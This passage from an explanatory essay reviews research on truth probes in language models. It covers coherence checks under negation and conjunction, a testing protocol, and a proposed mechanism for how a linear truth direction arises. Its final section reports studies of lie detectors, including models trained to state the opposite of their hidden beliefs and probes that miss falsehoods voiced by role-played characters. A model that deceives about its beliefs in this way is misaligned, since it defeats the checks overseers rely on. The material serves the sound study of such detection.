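A coherent probe can also be wrong. Suppose a probe tracks what a flat-earther believes. It labels "The earth is round" false, its negation true, and every conjunction that contains it false. These labels are consistent with one another, so coherence can't show whether a probe tracks the model's own view or that of a character such as Alice. The same weakness undermined CCS.

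The most informative test cases are statements the model gets wrong. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that reads its beliefs should label that statement true, along with "Sydney is the capital of Australia and Paris is in France", and label "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" false. A test that scores the probe against the facts would count all three labels as errors.

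The verdicts can also be probabilities, in which case "not A" should get 1 minus the probability of A. If A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.8, the probability of "A and B" must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" must add up to 1.7. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applies such checks to the probabilities that models output. The language model Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words, and by 0.293 when they were computed from its first-token scores. The model Jev, which returns probabilities directly, violated it by 0.064. The checks require no labels and also work for a probe's probabilities.

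*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking statements two at a time isn't enough to show that their probabilities are coherent. Suppose A, B and C each get a probability of 0.5, and every conjunction of two of them gets 0. Each pair is coherent by itself. But since no two statements can be true together, the probability that at least one of the three is true would be 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is impossible.

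A linear program can check whether a probe's probabilities for a group of statements are consistent with one another. They are consistent if nonnegative weights that sum to 1, assigned to all the combinations of truth values, can reproduce them. If no such weights exist, the solver can return multipliers that prove it, as in the check for entailment between two probes.

### A protocol for testing coherence

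1. Fix the layer, the token, the weights and the threshold before the test, and record which types of sentence the training data contained.
2. Choose pairs of unrelated statements on topics that weren't in the training data, with all four combinations of true and false equally common. Include common misconceptions.
3. For each pair, write A, B, their negations, "A and B" and "A or B". Use the same prompt and the same final token throughout, and put the two statements in both orders.
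4. Count how often the verdicts on each pair break the rules for "not", "and" and "or". Report each rule separately, since a probe that calls everything true satisfies the last two perfectly.
5. Look separately at pairs with one accepted and one rejected statement. The verdicts on "A and B" and "A or B" must differ there, which exposes a probe that only counts true statements.
6. Shuffle the verdicts on each type of sentence among pairs with the same truth values, and count again. For two true statements and 90% accuracy on each sentence, independent errors would make the verdicts on A, B and "A and B" clash 25% of the time. If the real verdicts clash much less often, errors about A carry over to sentences that contain A.
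7. Repeat the test with random characters, an unrelated premise, and an instruction to play a character with false beliefs in front of each sentence.

If a test of n cases finds no violations, it supports only an upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate for similar cases, at 95% confidence. A guarantee would require proving how the network's activation for "A and B" depends on its activations for A and for B.

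### How training could produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why they should represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that false statements tend to occur together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

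In a set of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because such labels normally mark events that a text presents as not having happened, and an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

Their main evidence is a small transformer trained on sequences of two facts, such as "Churchill's nationality, British, capital of France, Paris". In 99% of the sequences both answers were right, and in the rest both were random. The model memorised the right answers within about 1,000 training steps, but a linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about step 7,500. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer for the second fact when the first answer was wrong.

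The model compares the expected answer with the actual one. When it reads "Churchill's nationality", its attention layer adds a vector for the expected answer, "British", and when it reads the actual answer, it subtracts a vector for that answer. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter activation. Normalisation then rescales every activation to the same length, so the components that all sequences share end up larger after a right answer, and a linear readout can detect the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no hyperplane separates right answers from wrong ones at that point in their simplified model.

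The behaviour of larger models fits the hypothesis. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the activations towards "true" tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues present the small model as one way a truth direction might arise and don't claim that large models use the same mechanism.

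In this set-up, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often in the training data, so a misconception that most texts repeat would count as true. The training data also doesn't require the model to handle "not" or "and". The mechanism therefore explains why a truth direction might exist, but not why it should follow logic.

### Belief or a correlate of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann reject arguments that language models can't have beliefs. A system may need to track the truth to do other things well, and they consider it an empirical question whether a given model does. But they argue that anything in the model that counts as a belief should behave roughly as expected under negation and other logical operations.

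The best evidence that truth probes detect what a model believes comes from the later layers of capable models. In those layers, a direction fitted to simple facts also works on negated statements and conjunctions, and a shift in a premise changes the probe's output for the conclusion. Neither plausible wording nor a direction that tracks which things belong together can explain the results on negation.

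But those tests used simple, uncontroversial facts, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that such facts can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". To tell these apart, we need statements that fit one description but not another.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses checked by people. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. The researchers, including Bürger, who had proposed the two truth directions, call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

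*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors. When a prompt had asked for the lies, all four did better on more capable models, across 31 models. The study also included 13 models trained to hold a belief and state the opposite. On these, the two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

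There may also be more than one kind of truth direction. According to Poulis and colleagues, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models encode truth at several levels of generality, and that probes do not transfer between empirical, logical and fictional truth. A probe could then classify every factual statement in its test set correctly and still detect something narrower than belief.

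On present evidence, it is safer to say that truth probes read a correlate of truth than that they read the model's beliefs. In suitable layers, the signal they read closely follows truth for simple facts, and the model uses it to some extent. But the signal also changes with the prompt, with irrelevant text and with the character the model is playing. The change with character is the hardest to interpret, because a person acting a role also says false things without believing them, and a good belief probe should ignore the role. The evidence for belief would be much stronger if a probe's outputs stayed coherent on the model's own mistakes and remained the same when the model played a conspiracy theorist.
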